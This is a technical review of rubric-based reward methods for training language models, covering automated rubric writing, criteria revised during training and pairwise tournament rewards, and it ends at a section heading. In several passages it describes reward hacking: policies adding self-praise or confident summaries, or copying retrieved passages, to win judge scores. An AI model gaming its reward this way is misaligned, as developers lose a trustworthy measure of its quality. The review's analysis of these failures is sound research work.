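Another experiment tested whether rubrics help judges recognise good answers. Judges of various sizes rated 3,027 expert-approved answers and, for each one, a version that o3 had deliberately made worse. At every size, judges picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, especially one written with a reference answer. But the reference was probably the same expert-approved answer, in which case the rubric already described one of the two answers being rated.

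Rubrics also led to better policies with all four judges that Gunjal and colleagues tried in training. They argue that smaller judges benefit most. The gain was largest for the smallest judge, Qwen-7B, at 4.7 points, but it was only 0.1 for Qwen-14B, the least of the four.

### Writing rubrics without experts

Most prompts don't come with a physician's answer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, automated rubric writing for about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, writing, chat and instruction following. In the first stage, several language models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, draft criteria separately. Each is given a list of principles for good rubrics and a response to the prompt, to keep the criteria from becoming too generic. In the second stage, a model merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts.

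In the third stage, a model compares two high-scoring responses and adds criteria for what makes them exceptional. For example, a criterion that code should be correct might lead to a harder one about handling a particular edge case efficiently. Without harder criteria, a strong policy might meet the whole rubric in every rollout and learn nothing from it. Even Qwen3-235B, a large model, averaged only about 0.6 on rubrics that included them.

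Training on rubrics that GPT-5.1 wrote without any of these steps gave a HealthBench score of 60.9%. The first stage raised the score to 63.8%, merging raised it to 65.0%, and the harder criteria raised it to 66.2%. Li and colleagues also wrote new rubrics for the medical questions from *Rubrics as Rewards*, which raised the score from 47.7% with the original rubrics to 62.1%. Some of this larger gain probably comes from using newer models to write the rubrics, since GPT-5.1's rubrics did well without these steps, although on a different set of prompts.

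The new rubrics are also longer, averaging more than 30 criteria per medical prompt. Li and colleagues sampled eight rollouts per prompt, which required over 240 verdicts from the judge, about twice as many as 16 rollouts required with the original rubrics.

Their final model, based on Qwen3-14B, scored 69.3% on HealthBench, ahead of GPT-5's published 67.2%. It was also trained on GPT-5.1 responses that scored well on the rubrics, so its score isn't due to reinforcement learning alone. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science benchmark, it scored 58.5% and GPT-5 scored 85.7%. A small model trained on rubrics can apparently match a much stronger one at writing the kind of medical answer that rubrics reward while remaining well behind it in science.

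*RubricRAG* instead shows the rubric writer expert rubrics for similar prompts. Tkachenko and colleagues tried a version of this with expert rubrics for other tasks in the same benchmark and saw no improvement. They suggest that requirements may differ too much between tasks, even within one dataset.

### Criteria taken from documents

A published document can take the place of a reference answer. Goel and colleagues had Llama 4 Maverick read research papers and describe up to three problems that the researchers had faced in each. For each problem, it also wrote 15 criteria for a good plan to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4 cut each list to ten criteria and chose the best problem from each paper. The policy sees the problem but not the paper or the criteria. The judge is a copy of the policy from before training. It can still give useful feedback because checking a plan against a list is easier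 than thinking of everything on the list.

Both models and people evaluated the plans. Twenty-five machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 problems, and preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's in 70% of comparisons. The trained model's plans had an average rating of 7.9 out of 10, against 7.3 for the original's. The experts thought the trained model's plans were sounder and met more of the requirements, but were less clear (winning only 44% of comparisons) and less feasible (36%).

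The experts also rated 84% of the criteria as at least necessary for a good plan. In a list of ten, that leaves one or two that a good plan could fail. Some of these may describe what the paper's authors happened to do. For instance, one problem is to automatically improve the documentation that language models use to operate software tools. Its criteria include using trial and error, and deciding when to stop by comparing successive versions of the documentation. These look more like features of the published solution than requirements of the problem, and a plan with a different good solution would lose points.

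Bhattarai and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, worked on a larger scale, using GPT-OSS-120B to write questions and rubrics based on about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. The judge, the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, receives the relevant passage along with the rubric, so it doesn't have to rely on its training to check facts. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B, answers without the passage. Reinforcement learning raised its score on new questions from 26.1% to 71.7%, compared with 41.8% for supervised training on answers from the same documents.

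These scores come from the same judge that supplied the rewards, and nobody has compared its judgments with people's. The policy may therefore have learned to score well with this judge in particular. Each criterion also lists expected keywords, which might lead the judge to reward responses for using those words instead of for showing understanding.

Tests with answer keys give some independent support. On GPQA-Diamond, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3%, a gain of 16 of the 198 questions in a single training run. Each question has four options, so the original model did no better than guessing. On two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.8 percentage points.

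### Testing the criteria before training

Criteria that look sensible may still favour the wrong responses. Tkachenko and colleagues, at the company Handshake AI, test draft criteria on sample responses from a strong model and a weak one. For each criterion they calculate:

edge = pass rate of the strong model's responses − pass rate of the weak model's responses

In the experiments, GPT-5.1 provided five responses and Llama-3.1-8B provided three. If four of GPT-5.1's responses and one of Llama's meet a criterion, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. If all eight meet it, the edge is 0 and the criterion does not distinguish the two models' responses.

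The paper's method, Rubricon, starts with five draft rubrics and keeps the one with the highest average edge. It then adds criteria from the other drafts and new ones for any requirements in the prompt that the rubric missed. Next, a model writes deliberately bad responses that the rubric might fail to penalise. A reviewer model that isn't given the rubric lists the faults in these responses, which become new criteria. The first model also writes a response meant to meet every criterion, so the reviewer can look for anything still missing. Finally, Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a weak or evasive response could satisfy.

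Tkachenko and colleagues tested the generated rubric by ranking responses from eight models with it and with an expert's rubric for the same prompt. They calculated the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. The selected draft had an average correlation of 0.364 across four benchmarks, including HealthBench and PRBench. Adding criteria from the other drafts and the prompt didn't improve this. Looking for faults and omissions in new responses raised it to 0.395, and removing bad criteria raised it to 0.408. A second round raised it to 0.428.

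The best competing method, RRD, which repeatedly splits broad criteria into narrower ones, reached 0.393. Simply combining all five drafts gave 0.402 but used 103 criteria per prompt, compared with Rubricon's 32. Rubricon's 0.428 is still only a moderate correlation, so its rankings often differ from the experts'. On a separate set of difficult human preference comparisons, Rubricon agreed with people 59.8% of the time, barely more than the closest competitor's 59.3%.

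Tkachenko and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. The model scored 73.9% on 500 other prompts when trained with Rubricon's rubrics, 70.8% with RRD's rubrics, and about 61% before training. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods is 2.1 to 4.3 points, and Rubricon still scored higher when two other models regraded the responses. The researchers report no training results for unrefined drafts or physicians' rubrics, so we can't tell how much the refinement added or how far the method still is from expert quality.

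The edge calculation also assumes that the strong model's responses are better on whatever the criterion measures. If strong models write needlessly long answers, for example, a reasonable criterion about concision might have a negative edge, and Rubricon would remove it. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the finished rubrics, which should still take far less time than writing them from scratch.

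### What goes wrong in the criteria

Some criteria test several things at once. One in the bicarbonate rubric requires the response to accurately use the patient's weight, pH, carbon dioxide pressure and bicarbonate level. If a response uses only three of these, the judge has to give full credit or none, and may choose differently if it grades the same response again. Under PRBench's rule that each criterion should test one thing, this would become four criteria, each with a smaller weight so that copying numbers from the question doesn't count for too much.

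Faults in the prompt or reference answer can also end up in the rubric. One science question used by Gunjal and colleagues asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene, and what effect "immulcifiers" (presumably emulsifiers) have. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. The rubric has seven criteria, one of which requires an explanation of how immulcifiers affect solubility. A response that questions the word could therefore score lower than one that confidently explains it. The reference supports only one of the seven criteria, so the others depend on what the rubric-writing model knows about chemistry.

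A more detailed reference can make the criteria too narrow. Tkachenko and colleagues had a model compare responses with an expert's answer and turn the responses' shortcomings into criteria. The model often made the expert's particular choices into requirements, which would penalise other correct answers.

Pitfalls are especially easy to get wrong because their wording can describe either a good response or a bad one. In the boric acid rubric, the Pitfall is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something about ionic compounds, which is true of a good response. In the bicarbonate rubric, it is that the response "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection, which is true of a bad one. Both have a weight of −1. If a judge takes them literally, subtracting a point for each match punishes the good chemistry answer, and adding a point rewards the bad medical one. The positive wording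 that Gunjal and colleagues used in training solves this if it is consistent.

Their Pitfalls still didn't improve the HealthBench-1k score. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that a model writing a rubric may not be good at predicting which mistakes the policy will make. When Li and colleagues added criteria with negative weights, their HealthBench score fell from 66.2% to 63.2%, which they attribute to judges' low accuracy on such criteria. Both explanations could be true, and neither result shows that a well-written penalty with an accurate judge would be useless.

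A penalty reworded as a requirement can be too easy to satisfy. Rubricon's first draft for the peanut question included a criterion that the response should not reassure the user that the situation is safe to manage at home. A response that gave no advice would pass. Rubricon removed this and several similar criteria, and the correlation with the physicians' ranking for this one prompt rose from 0.42 to 0.93.

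Missing criteria are harder to find than bad ones because reviewers see only the criteria in the rubric. Rubricon has a model write deliberately bad responses before training, which reveals some gaps, but only those the responses exploit. The policy may later discover a way to score well that appeared in none of the sample responses, and training will reinforce it if the rubric doesn't penalize it.

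## Criteria revised while the model trains

A fixed rubric may suit the policy at first but later become outdated. As the policy learns to meet the criteria, more of its rollouts get the same score, which weakens GRPO's training signal. New faults also appear, such as the self-praise that Huang and colleagues had to veto.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of what a rubric can miss. A user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric awards nine points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two responses say this and get full marks. One adds an unnecessary remark about solubility in acid, and the other adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide. Rezaei and colleagues count the second addition as a merit that the rubric fails to reward.

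They also offer a mathematical argument for revision. Suppose the true quality of a response is a weighted sum of criteria, and the rubric contains only some of them. Training should follow the gradient of true quality, meaning the direction of change that improves it fastest, but it follows the gradient of the rubric score instead. The gap between the two has a limit:

‖true gradient − rubric gradient‖ ≤ S × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

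The w's are the weights of the m missing criteria, and S measures how sensitive the policy's log-probabilities are to changes in its parameters. If the missing weights total 4 and a revision adds one of the missing criteria, with weight 3, the limit falls to a quarter of its old value.

Adding a criterion only works if it is part of the true standard. The one in the limewater example isn't, because sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky. A revised rubric that rewarded the extra sentence would teach the policy a mistake.

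### Comparing the policy with an earlier version

Rezaei and colleagues add criteria just before each update. For each prompt, they sample responses from the current policy and from a control policy, which is either the original model or the policy from the previous step. A language model, o3-mini, then compares eight pairs, each with one response from each policy. It looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover and turns them into weighted criteria. They instruct it to base every criterion on something in one of the responses and to watch for attempts to game the rubric.

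Another call merges duplicates, leaving about eight new criteria. GPT-4.1-mini judges the rollouts against these and the original human-written criteria, and GRPO updates the policy. In the published algorithm, the list of new criteria starts empty each time, so they don't accumulate. Training passes through the data three times, so each prompt gets three separate sets of additions.

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The general prompts had an average of 10.4 human-written criteria, and the expert prompts, in science and mathematics, had 18. The two rubric columns in the table show scores on held-out prompts, graded only on human-written criteria. The AlpacaEval benchmark uses a language model to compare responses with another model's. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long responses.

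| Training reward | General rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Expert rubrics | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 33.6 | 34.7 |
| Human-written rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 39.2 | 36.2 |
| … plus fixed general requirements | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 39.7 | 36.6 |
| … plus criteria from single responses | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 40.9 | 33.6 |
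| … plus comparisons with original model | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 41.4 | 37.6 |
| … plus comparisons with previous step | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 41.5 | 38.1 |

The largest gain over fixed human rubrics is on AlpacaEval, from 46.4% to 55.0%. Correcting for length reduces this to between 2.4 and 3.5 points, so longer responses probably account for much of the gain. The largest gain on GPQA-Diamond, 1.9 points, amounts to about four of the 198 questions.

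The middle rows of the table help separate the effect of revising criteria from the effect of having more of them. Adding the same general requirements to every prompt lowered the score on general rubrics, so extra criteria don't always help. In the next row, o3-mini wrote extra criteria after reading single responses from the original model, without seeing how the policy changed during training. On the held-out human rubrics, these criteria gave 1.9 points of the full method's 2.2-point gain on general prompts and 1.7 of its 2.3-point gain on expert ones. They gave much less of the gain on AlpacaEval and lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond.

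Drawing a response from the current policy seems to help, but the experiment can't show how much, because the full method also differs in showing o3-mini a pair of responses. A cleaner test would compare pairs from the original model with pairs from the current one, using the same number of criteria.

The new criteria vary in quality. One sample prompt in the paper asks for an economical way to make a cyclohexane compound from glyoxal. The human rubric already requires glyoxal as the starting material, and the revised rubric repeats the requirement in slightly different words, despite the merging step. For the other version of the method, the paper lists six new criteria for the same prompt, five of which concern protecting human neurons. This may be an error in preparing the figure. If criteria like these were used in training, no sensible answer about glyoxal could have met them.

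### Rubrics that follow the agent's research

Facts are harder to handle when the task is to write a research report. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web and scientific papers, then writes a long answer with citations. Because a rubric writer working from memory may not know what such an answer should contain, for most prompts they first ran a web search on the question and had GPT-4.1 write criteria from the results. These initial criteria stay in use throughout training.

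At every step, GPT-4.1 reads all the rollouts for a prompt together, including their search results, so it has more information than the policy had in any single rollout. It writes positive criteria for useful material that the rubric doesn't yet cover and negative criteria for undesirable behaviour. For example, a negative criterion can penalise copying retrieved passages word for word, which could otherwise raise the policy's citation score.

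After GPT-4.1-mini judges the rollouts, the system drops any added criterion on which they all scored the same. It ranks the remaining added criteria by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps a limited number with the highest values.

Dropping a tied criterion makes no difference to GRPO at that step, because the criterion doesn't change how the rollouts compare, but it may matter later. If every rollout has stopped copying passages, the rule against copying is dropped, and the policy can go back to copying until GPT-4.1 detects it again. The ranking also favours criteria that about half the rollouts meet. With yes-or-no verdicts, the standard deviation is 0.5 if half of them meet a criterion but 0.33 if only one in eight does. A criterion that catches a rare but serious error could therefore be dropped in favour of one about a trivial difference in style.

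Reinforcement learning raised the agent's average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6. Revising the criteria explains only a small part of this gain. When Shao and colleagues trained with the initial search-based criteria alone, the average was at most 2 points lower, although the gap widened over 2,500 steps. Because that run added no criteria at all, the comparison doesn't show whether writing the same number of criteria at the start would have worked as well.

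A separate test shows that the source of the initial criteria also matters. The model's average score was 54.7 before training. After 500 steps with fixed rubrics, it was 54.8 with a single general rubric, 55.6 with rubrics written from memory and 56.7 with search-based rubrics. Even with search, nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark of scientific literature reviews, and the score on another benchmark fell.

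### Errors among the highest-scoring responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) conclude that a rubric's most damaging mistakes are in ranking the best responses. If it ranks those correctly, misjudging poor responses does almost no harm.

Their argument starts from the usual objective in reinforcement learning, which rewards high scores but penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Zhang and colleagues express both the true quality and the rubric score of a response as its rank among the original model's responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The trained policy's win rate against the original model is then:

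win rate = ∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

Here u is the rank the rubric gives a response, and q(u) is the rank the response deserves. The exponential makes high values of u dominate. With β = 0.1, the trained policy draws 63% of its responses from the top tenth of the rubric's ranking and fewer than one in 10,000 from the bottom tenth.

Putting some simple errors into the formula gives the following win rates. A smaller β lets the policy move further from the original model.

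| Error in the rubric's ranking | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.0% |
| Worst half in reverse order | 89.8% | 99.0% |
| Best tenth in reverse order | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Best half in reverse order | 59.5% | 51.0% |

Training loses nearly all its benefit if the reward reverses the ranking of the best half of responses, but little if it reverses the worst half. An error confined to the best tenth does little harm at first but serious harm as optimisation continues. This fits the common pattern in which a policy improves for a while and then gets worse.

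The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the rubric score depends only on true quality, but real judges also respond to length and tone, and may score two equally good responses differently. It also assumes there are no ties, which are common with rubrics. Zhang and colleagues worry that an excellent response will often tie with a great one.

The formula also supports a slightly different conclusion from theirs. The exponential applies to u, the rank given by the rubric, so the result depends on the true quality of the responses the rubric ranks highest, which may include terrible ones. In the calculation above, the worst half only swap ranks with each other, so none of them gets a high score. A self-praising response that fools the judge would get a high score, and comparing excellent responses is unlikely to reveal this problem. A developer would have to look at what the policy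 is producing, as Rezaei and colleagues do.

Zhang and colleagues revise their rubrics before training instead of during it. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric for each prompt and uses it to score a pool of responses from other models. It then rewrites the rubric to capture what distinguishes the two highest-scoring responses, and repeats the process with the new rubric. In one example, about a patient with serious symptoms, two strong responses tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. Only one of the responses had recommended that imaging.

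They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on rubrics at several stages of refinement. "Good" responses came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the diverse pool from several strong models. The accuracy column shows how often each rubric agreed with GPT-4.1 about pairs of fairly strong responses, with ties counted as errors. The win rate is measured on medical prompts against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family as the policy.

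| Rubric | Accuracy on strong responses | Medical win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 40.3% | 21.7% | 30.0% |
| Refined with one good pair | 42.2% | 22.4% | 29.1% |
| Refined with one great pair | 45.8% | 26.5% | 31.6% |
| Refined with four great pairs | 49.2% | 31.4% | 33.5% |
| Refined with four great, diverse pairs | 47.9% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

One rubric was revised once with a good pair, and another was revised once with a great pair. The great pair led to a win rate 4.1 points higher, so the content of a revision seems to matter as well as the number of criteria it adds. Using four pairs instead of one may simply have produced a longer rubric.

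The last two rows fit the theory less neatly, because diverse responses produced the better policy but the less accurate rubric. The accuracy test used ordinary pairs from Qwen3-8B rather than only the very best responses, so it may have measured accuracy on the wrong set of responses. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates. Zhang and colleagues chose this setup to keep differences between two models' preferences from affecting the experiment, but it makes the HealthBench column, which uses physician-written criteria, better evidence of real improvement than the win rates.

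In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics or on rubrics refined with one pair soon peaked and then declined. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A better rubric evidently stays useful longer, but there is still some reason to keep revising it during training.

### Learning which criteria work

All three methods so far prompt a language model to write criteria but don't train it to write better ones. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives criteria from preference comparisons by contrasting the preferred response with the rejected one. Some criteria are hard rules, which state explicit constraints, and others are principles, which describe less tangible qualities. Liu, Xu and colleagues used the resulting collection to train Rubric-RM, a rubric-based reward model that beat other reward models of its size by 8.4%.

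Rubric-RM learned by imitating examples of rubrics and judgements. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of data and adds reinforcement learning. Its system, Rubric-ARM, has a rubric writer and a judge, both based on Qwen3-8B. In each round, the judge trains first while the rubric writer is frozen. The judge is rewarded when it picks the response that the dataset marks as preferred, and a smaller check rewards it for addressing every criterion. Then the judge is frozen and the rubric writer trains, earning a reward when its rubric leads the judge to the right choice. Each round uses a fresh part of the dataset.

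One test question is whether a thumb war is violent. Rubric-ARM generated a hard rule that the response must address thumb wars specifically, so its judge rejected a response about armed conflict. Another judge preferred that response, and a third reached no decision.

Across ten benchmarks, Rubric-ARM picked the better response 74.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for Rubric-RM and 58.9% for an untrained Qwen3-8B doing both jobs. A policy trained with DPO using Rubric-ARM also averaged 51.7 on two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, compared with 48.6 using Rubric-RM.

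Training the rubric writer before the judge lowered the average accuracy from 74.8% to 72.4%. Most of the drop came from one benchmark of precise instructions, and without it the difference is about 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues also explain why the judge should go first, using a theorem that updates to the rubric writer are noisier. The theorem's main assumption about gradient sizes is its conclusion rearranged, so the experiment is better evidence.

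The Rubric-ARM paper also compares its policies with the policy from Rezaei and colleagues, using the scores reported in the earlier paper. Rubric-ARM's best DPO policy scores 44.0% on length-controlled AlpacaEval, against 30.4% for the earlier policy. But the same untrained model scores 36.2% in the Rubric-ARM paper and 28.2% in the earlier one, so much of the gap existed before training.

Rubric-ARM's criteria improve in response to the judge's mistakes, but they don't adapt to the policy as it trains, because the dataset is fixed and the rubric writer finishes learning before the policy starts. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one copy of Qwen3-8B as both policy and rubric writer, with a different prompt for each role, and switches between the roles every 50 steps. The judge is a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, which is not trained.

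The rubric writer's reward depends on how far apart its rubric pushes the judge's scores for a better and a worse response:

reward = 0.7 × (score of better response − score of worse response) + 0.3 × format

The format term is 1 if the judge can parse the rubric and 0 otherwise. A rubric that leads the judge to give scores of 0.8 and 0.5 earns 0.51.

No person labels the pairs of responses, which come in three kinds. In the first, the better response comes from the current policy and the worse one from the policy 20 to 100 steps earlier, on the assumption that training has improved it. In the second, the model reads a response, guesses what question it answers and responds to that guess. The new response counts as worse because it may not address the original question. In the third, the better response comes from a policy that was shown the rubric and the worse one from a policy that wasn't.

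The resulting policy averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks. With the same judge, rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B gave 67.5% and rubrics from GPT-4.1 gave 66.7%. A conventional reward model, which was much better at picking preferred responses in tests, gave 59.7%.

EvoLM also did better than a version that trained the rubric writer first and the policy afterwards. This comparison is the closest to a test of whether criteria should change as the policy does, but again two things differed. The sequential version couldn't compare earlier and later responses, because its policy was fixed while the rubric writer learned. It may have done worse because its training pairs were poorer.

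### When the rubric writer and the policy agree too easily

EvoLM's assumption that later responses are better is also its main weakness. If the judge gives higher scores to responses with confident summaries, the policy may learn to add one to every response. Later responses then contain more summaries than earlier ones, so the rubric writer gets a higher reward for criteria that favour summaries. Those criteria increase the policy's reward for adding them, and the pattern is even clearer in the next set of pairs. Shan and Shao list such feedback loops among the risks of updating rubrics and policy together.

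During training, EvoLM's criteria change from vague requests for mathematical accuracy to specific answers, such as 144. A small judge can easily check a response against that number. But the same model writes the criteria and answers the question, so if it makes the same mistake in both roles, the rubric will reward the mistake.

In the method's defence, the judge stays frozen, and the final tests don't depend on EvoLM's own rubrics. The policy's largest gain was on HumanEval+, where it scored 86.2% and the next-best method 80.5%. This benchmark runs code against tests, so code that only appeals to the judge would fail. Li and colleagues also measured how often rubrics ranked pairs of HealthBench responses the same way as expert rubrics did. EvoLM's rubrics agreed with the experts' on 58.4% of pairs, and GPT-4.1's on 52.5%. This is some evidence against a drift away from expert standards,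 though guessing would produce about 50% agreement.

Shao and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, the model their agent started from. After 1,000 steps, the agent's average rose by 4.4 points, against 5.7 with the GPT models. The loop therefore doesn't seem to need a stronger model to keep it from drifting, at least for runs of this length. But a slow drift might not show in either this experiment or EvoLM's, where the policy had only 500 updates.

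### Scores on a moving scale

Once the rubric changes, a rise or fall in reward no longer shows whether the policy is getting better or worse. Response B in the bicarbonate example earned 4.3 of 5.3 points, a reward of 0.81. If a revision adds a criterion worth 1.0 about when to repeat the blood tests, the same text gets 4.3 of 6.3, or 0.68.

GRPO handles changing criteria fairly well because all the rollouts in a group are scored with the same rubric. Monitoring is harder, so Rezaei and colleagues tested the policy ten times per pass through the data, using separate prompts with fixed human rubrics. A fixed test like this seems essential, since Shao and colleagues found that higher training rewards didn't necessarily go with better benchmark scores.

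The meaning of a criterion can also shift while its wording stays the same. Shan and Shao call this semantic drift and give three causes. First, the policy's responses change, so a criterion such as "factual accuracy" may separate right answers from wrong ones early in training but distinguish only fine details later. Second, the policy may learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without fulfilling its purpose. Third, if the judge is also learning, it may start to apply the criterion differently.

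They propose to measure drift by scoring a fixed set of responses at intervals:

drift = 1 − correlation(scores at step t, scores at the start)

If the correlation falls to 0.9, drift is 0.1. Once drift passed some threshold, the developer would rewrite the criterion or ask people to check it. Shan and Shao say that the measure still needs testing. It would probably detect a judge that has started to rank the responses differently, but it would miss one whose scores have all risen by the same amount, because the correlation would stay at 1. It also would not detect the other two causes. A frozen judge gives the same fixed responses much the same scores, however well the policy has learned to exploit it.

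### What revision costs

Rezaei and colleagues' method needs eight comparisons and a merging call each time a prompt comes up. For their 3,364 training prompts, seen three times each, that makes about 91,000 extra calls to a language model. The control policy must also generate responses to compare with the policy's, and the judge has about eight more criteria to assess in each of 16 rollouts.

DR Tulu makes only one rubric-writing request per prompt at each training step, and its limit on added criteria keeps the judge's work from growing. The final run still took 27,000 GPU-hours. The sources don't give the share spent on revising criteria, and training an agent that searches the web takes a lot of compute even without revision.

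EvoLM avoids the cost of an outside model but has to train its rubric writer. Every method in its comparison had 500 policy updates, but EvoLM alternates between training the policy and the rubric writer in equal blocks, so it used roughly 500 more updates on the rubric writer. Part of its 1.8-point advantage over an untrained rubric writer reflects that extra computation.

Xu and colleagues do most of the computation before the policy starts to learn. Their trained system took 33.5 seconds to write rubrics and judge 100 examples, compared with 105 seconds for Rubric-RM, which tends to write longer lists. Zhang and colleagues also prepare their rubrics in advance and can reuse them for any number of training runs. Neither method can adapt if the policy finds a new way to exploit the rubrics partway through training.

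## Judging the whole answer instead of a list

A rubric rewards only what someone has written down, however often developers revise it. The alternative is to have the judge read the whole answer and decide how good it is, or which of two answers is better.

### The case for overall judgement

Quality can depend on how the parts of an answer fit together. Suppose a response to the bicarbonate question recommends 150 mEq over the first four hours, explains why a partial correction comes first, but ends with a summary for the nurse that lists the dose to give as 780 mEq. A judge that checks the seven criteria one at a time could mark them all as met. Someone reading the whole response would notice the contradiction and stop trusting the response. The rubric writer could add a criterion about consistency, but would have to anticipate the problem, and no list covers every way an answer can go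 wrong.

*Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a training prompt that asked for a research methodology on poor sanitation in South African low-cost housing. One rollout was a plausible plan with a section headed "Queenship and Reliability". The rubric had criteria for clarity and academic tone, but nobody would have thought to write one against that heading. The rollout got the lowest reward in its group.

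Comparing two answers is also often easier than scoring one. A judge that rates answers out of ten has to apply the same standard to every answer, whereas GRPO only needs a ranking of the rollouts within each group. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, argue that scoring gets harder as training goes on, because the rollouts become more alike and their scores fall into a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9. When they scored one group of rollouts repeatedly, a single rollout's score varied about as much between attempts as scores varied between rollouts. GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so it magnifies these small differences whether or not they are real.

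### Reward models that reason

The oldest way to judge a whole answer is with a conventional reward model, which can learn preferences that annotators would struggle to put into words. A developer can instead prompt a language model to rate the answer, which requires no training data.

A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score or verdict. Some also write their own criteria first. Rubric-ARM, for instance, generates criteria for a prompt and then uses them to choose between two responses. This makes the distinction between a rubric and overall judgement less clear, since the criteria are written down but no person has to approve them.

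DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, has used its own models this way. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 judged answers to open-ended questions during alignment training, voting several times on each judgement. On RewardBench, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, V3 scored 87.0% with one vote and 89.6% with a majority vote of six. Scores on reasoning questions rose the most.

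For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces conventional reward models with a combination of "rubric-guided RL data" and a generative reward model, which DeepSeek also trains by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek describes this as unifying the roles of policy and judge, and the resulting scores are, by its own assessment, highly robust.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

GRPO needs a number for each rollout, so a method based on comparisons has to convert wins into a score. Yang and colleagues do this with knockout tournaments. In the simplest version, the system pairs eight rollouts at random, and a judge that has read the rubric picks a winner from each pair. Each winner gets a point and goes through to the next round. After three rounds the champion has 3 points, the losing finalist 2, the two losing semi-finalists 1 each, and the other four rollouts none. The system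 then rescales the points:

tournament reward = (points − lowest in group) / (highest in group − lowest in group)

This gives a reward of 1 to the champion, 0.67 to the finalist, 0.33 to each semi-finalist and 0 to the other four. Rollouts in the correct format get an extra point. If all eight are in the correct format, their GRPO advantages are about 2.02 for the champion, 1.07 for the finalist, 0.12 for each semi-finalist and −0.83 for the rest.

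The result of a single tournament depends heavily on the draw. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best rollout has a one-in-seven chance of meeting the best in the first round and getting the same score as the worst, −0.83. Yang and colleagues therefore run several tournaments with new draws and add up the points.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues, mostly at Alibaba, instead seed a knockout tournament with a rough ranking of the rollouts. To get this ranking, the policy writes one response by always choosing the most likely next word, and the judge compares each of the other rollouts with it. The seeding keeps strong rollouts from meeting in the early rounds. The final ranking sets the reward, which falls in equal steps from 1 for first place to 0 for last.

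*MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) compares every pair of rollouts on each criterion separately. In the paper's example, a user wants a poem about a girl who doesn't give him butterflies, because butterflies leave and his feelings won't. The policy writes eight poems, and the judge compares them on four criteria, including poetic craft and sincerity. Each poem gets a win rate for each criterion, with a tie counting as half a win. The method then adjusts the original weights, giving more weight to criteria that separate the poems clearly and less to criteria that rank them much as others do.

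The best and worst weighted results on each criterion define two imaginary poems, one that matches the group's best on everything and one that matches its worst. The reward depends on the distance of a real poem from each:

reward = distance from worst / (distance from worst + distance from best)

The strongest poem is 0.2316 from the worst and 0.0133 from the best, so its reward is 0.95. The weakest gets 0.07.

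The table shows how many judge calls each method needs for one prompt.

| Method | 8 rollouts | 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score per rollout | 8 | 16 |
| One knockout tournament | 7 | 15 |
| Three knockout tournaments | 21 | 45 |
| Seeded knockout, each pair judged in both orders | 28 | 60 |
| Every pair once | 28 | 120 |
| Every pair once on each of four criteria | 112 | 480 |

Comparing every pair of 16 rollouts takes 120 calls, the same number as checking each rollout one criterion at a time against medical rubrics that average 7.5 criteria. So pairwise comparison doesn't always take more calls than a checklist.

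Training can take longer even with fewer calls, though. A single tournament needs one fewer call than scoring eight rollouts independently, but in Yang and colleagues' experiments, training took 59.7 hours with the tournament and an average of 11.5 hours with independent scoring. In each comparison, the judge reads two long reports instead of one, and later rounds can't start until earlier ones finish.

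### Whether comparisons train better policies

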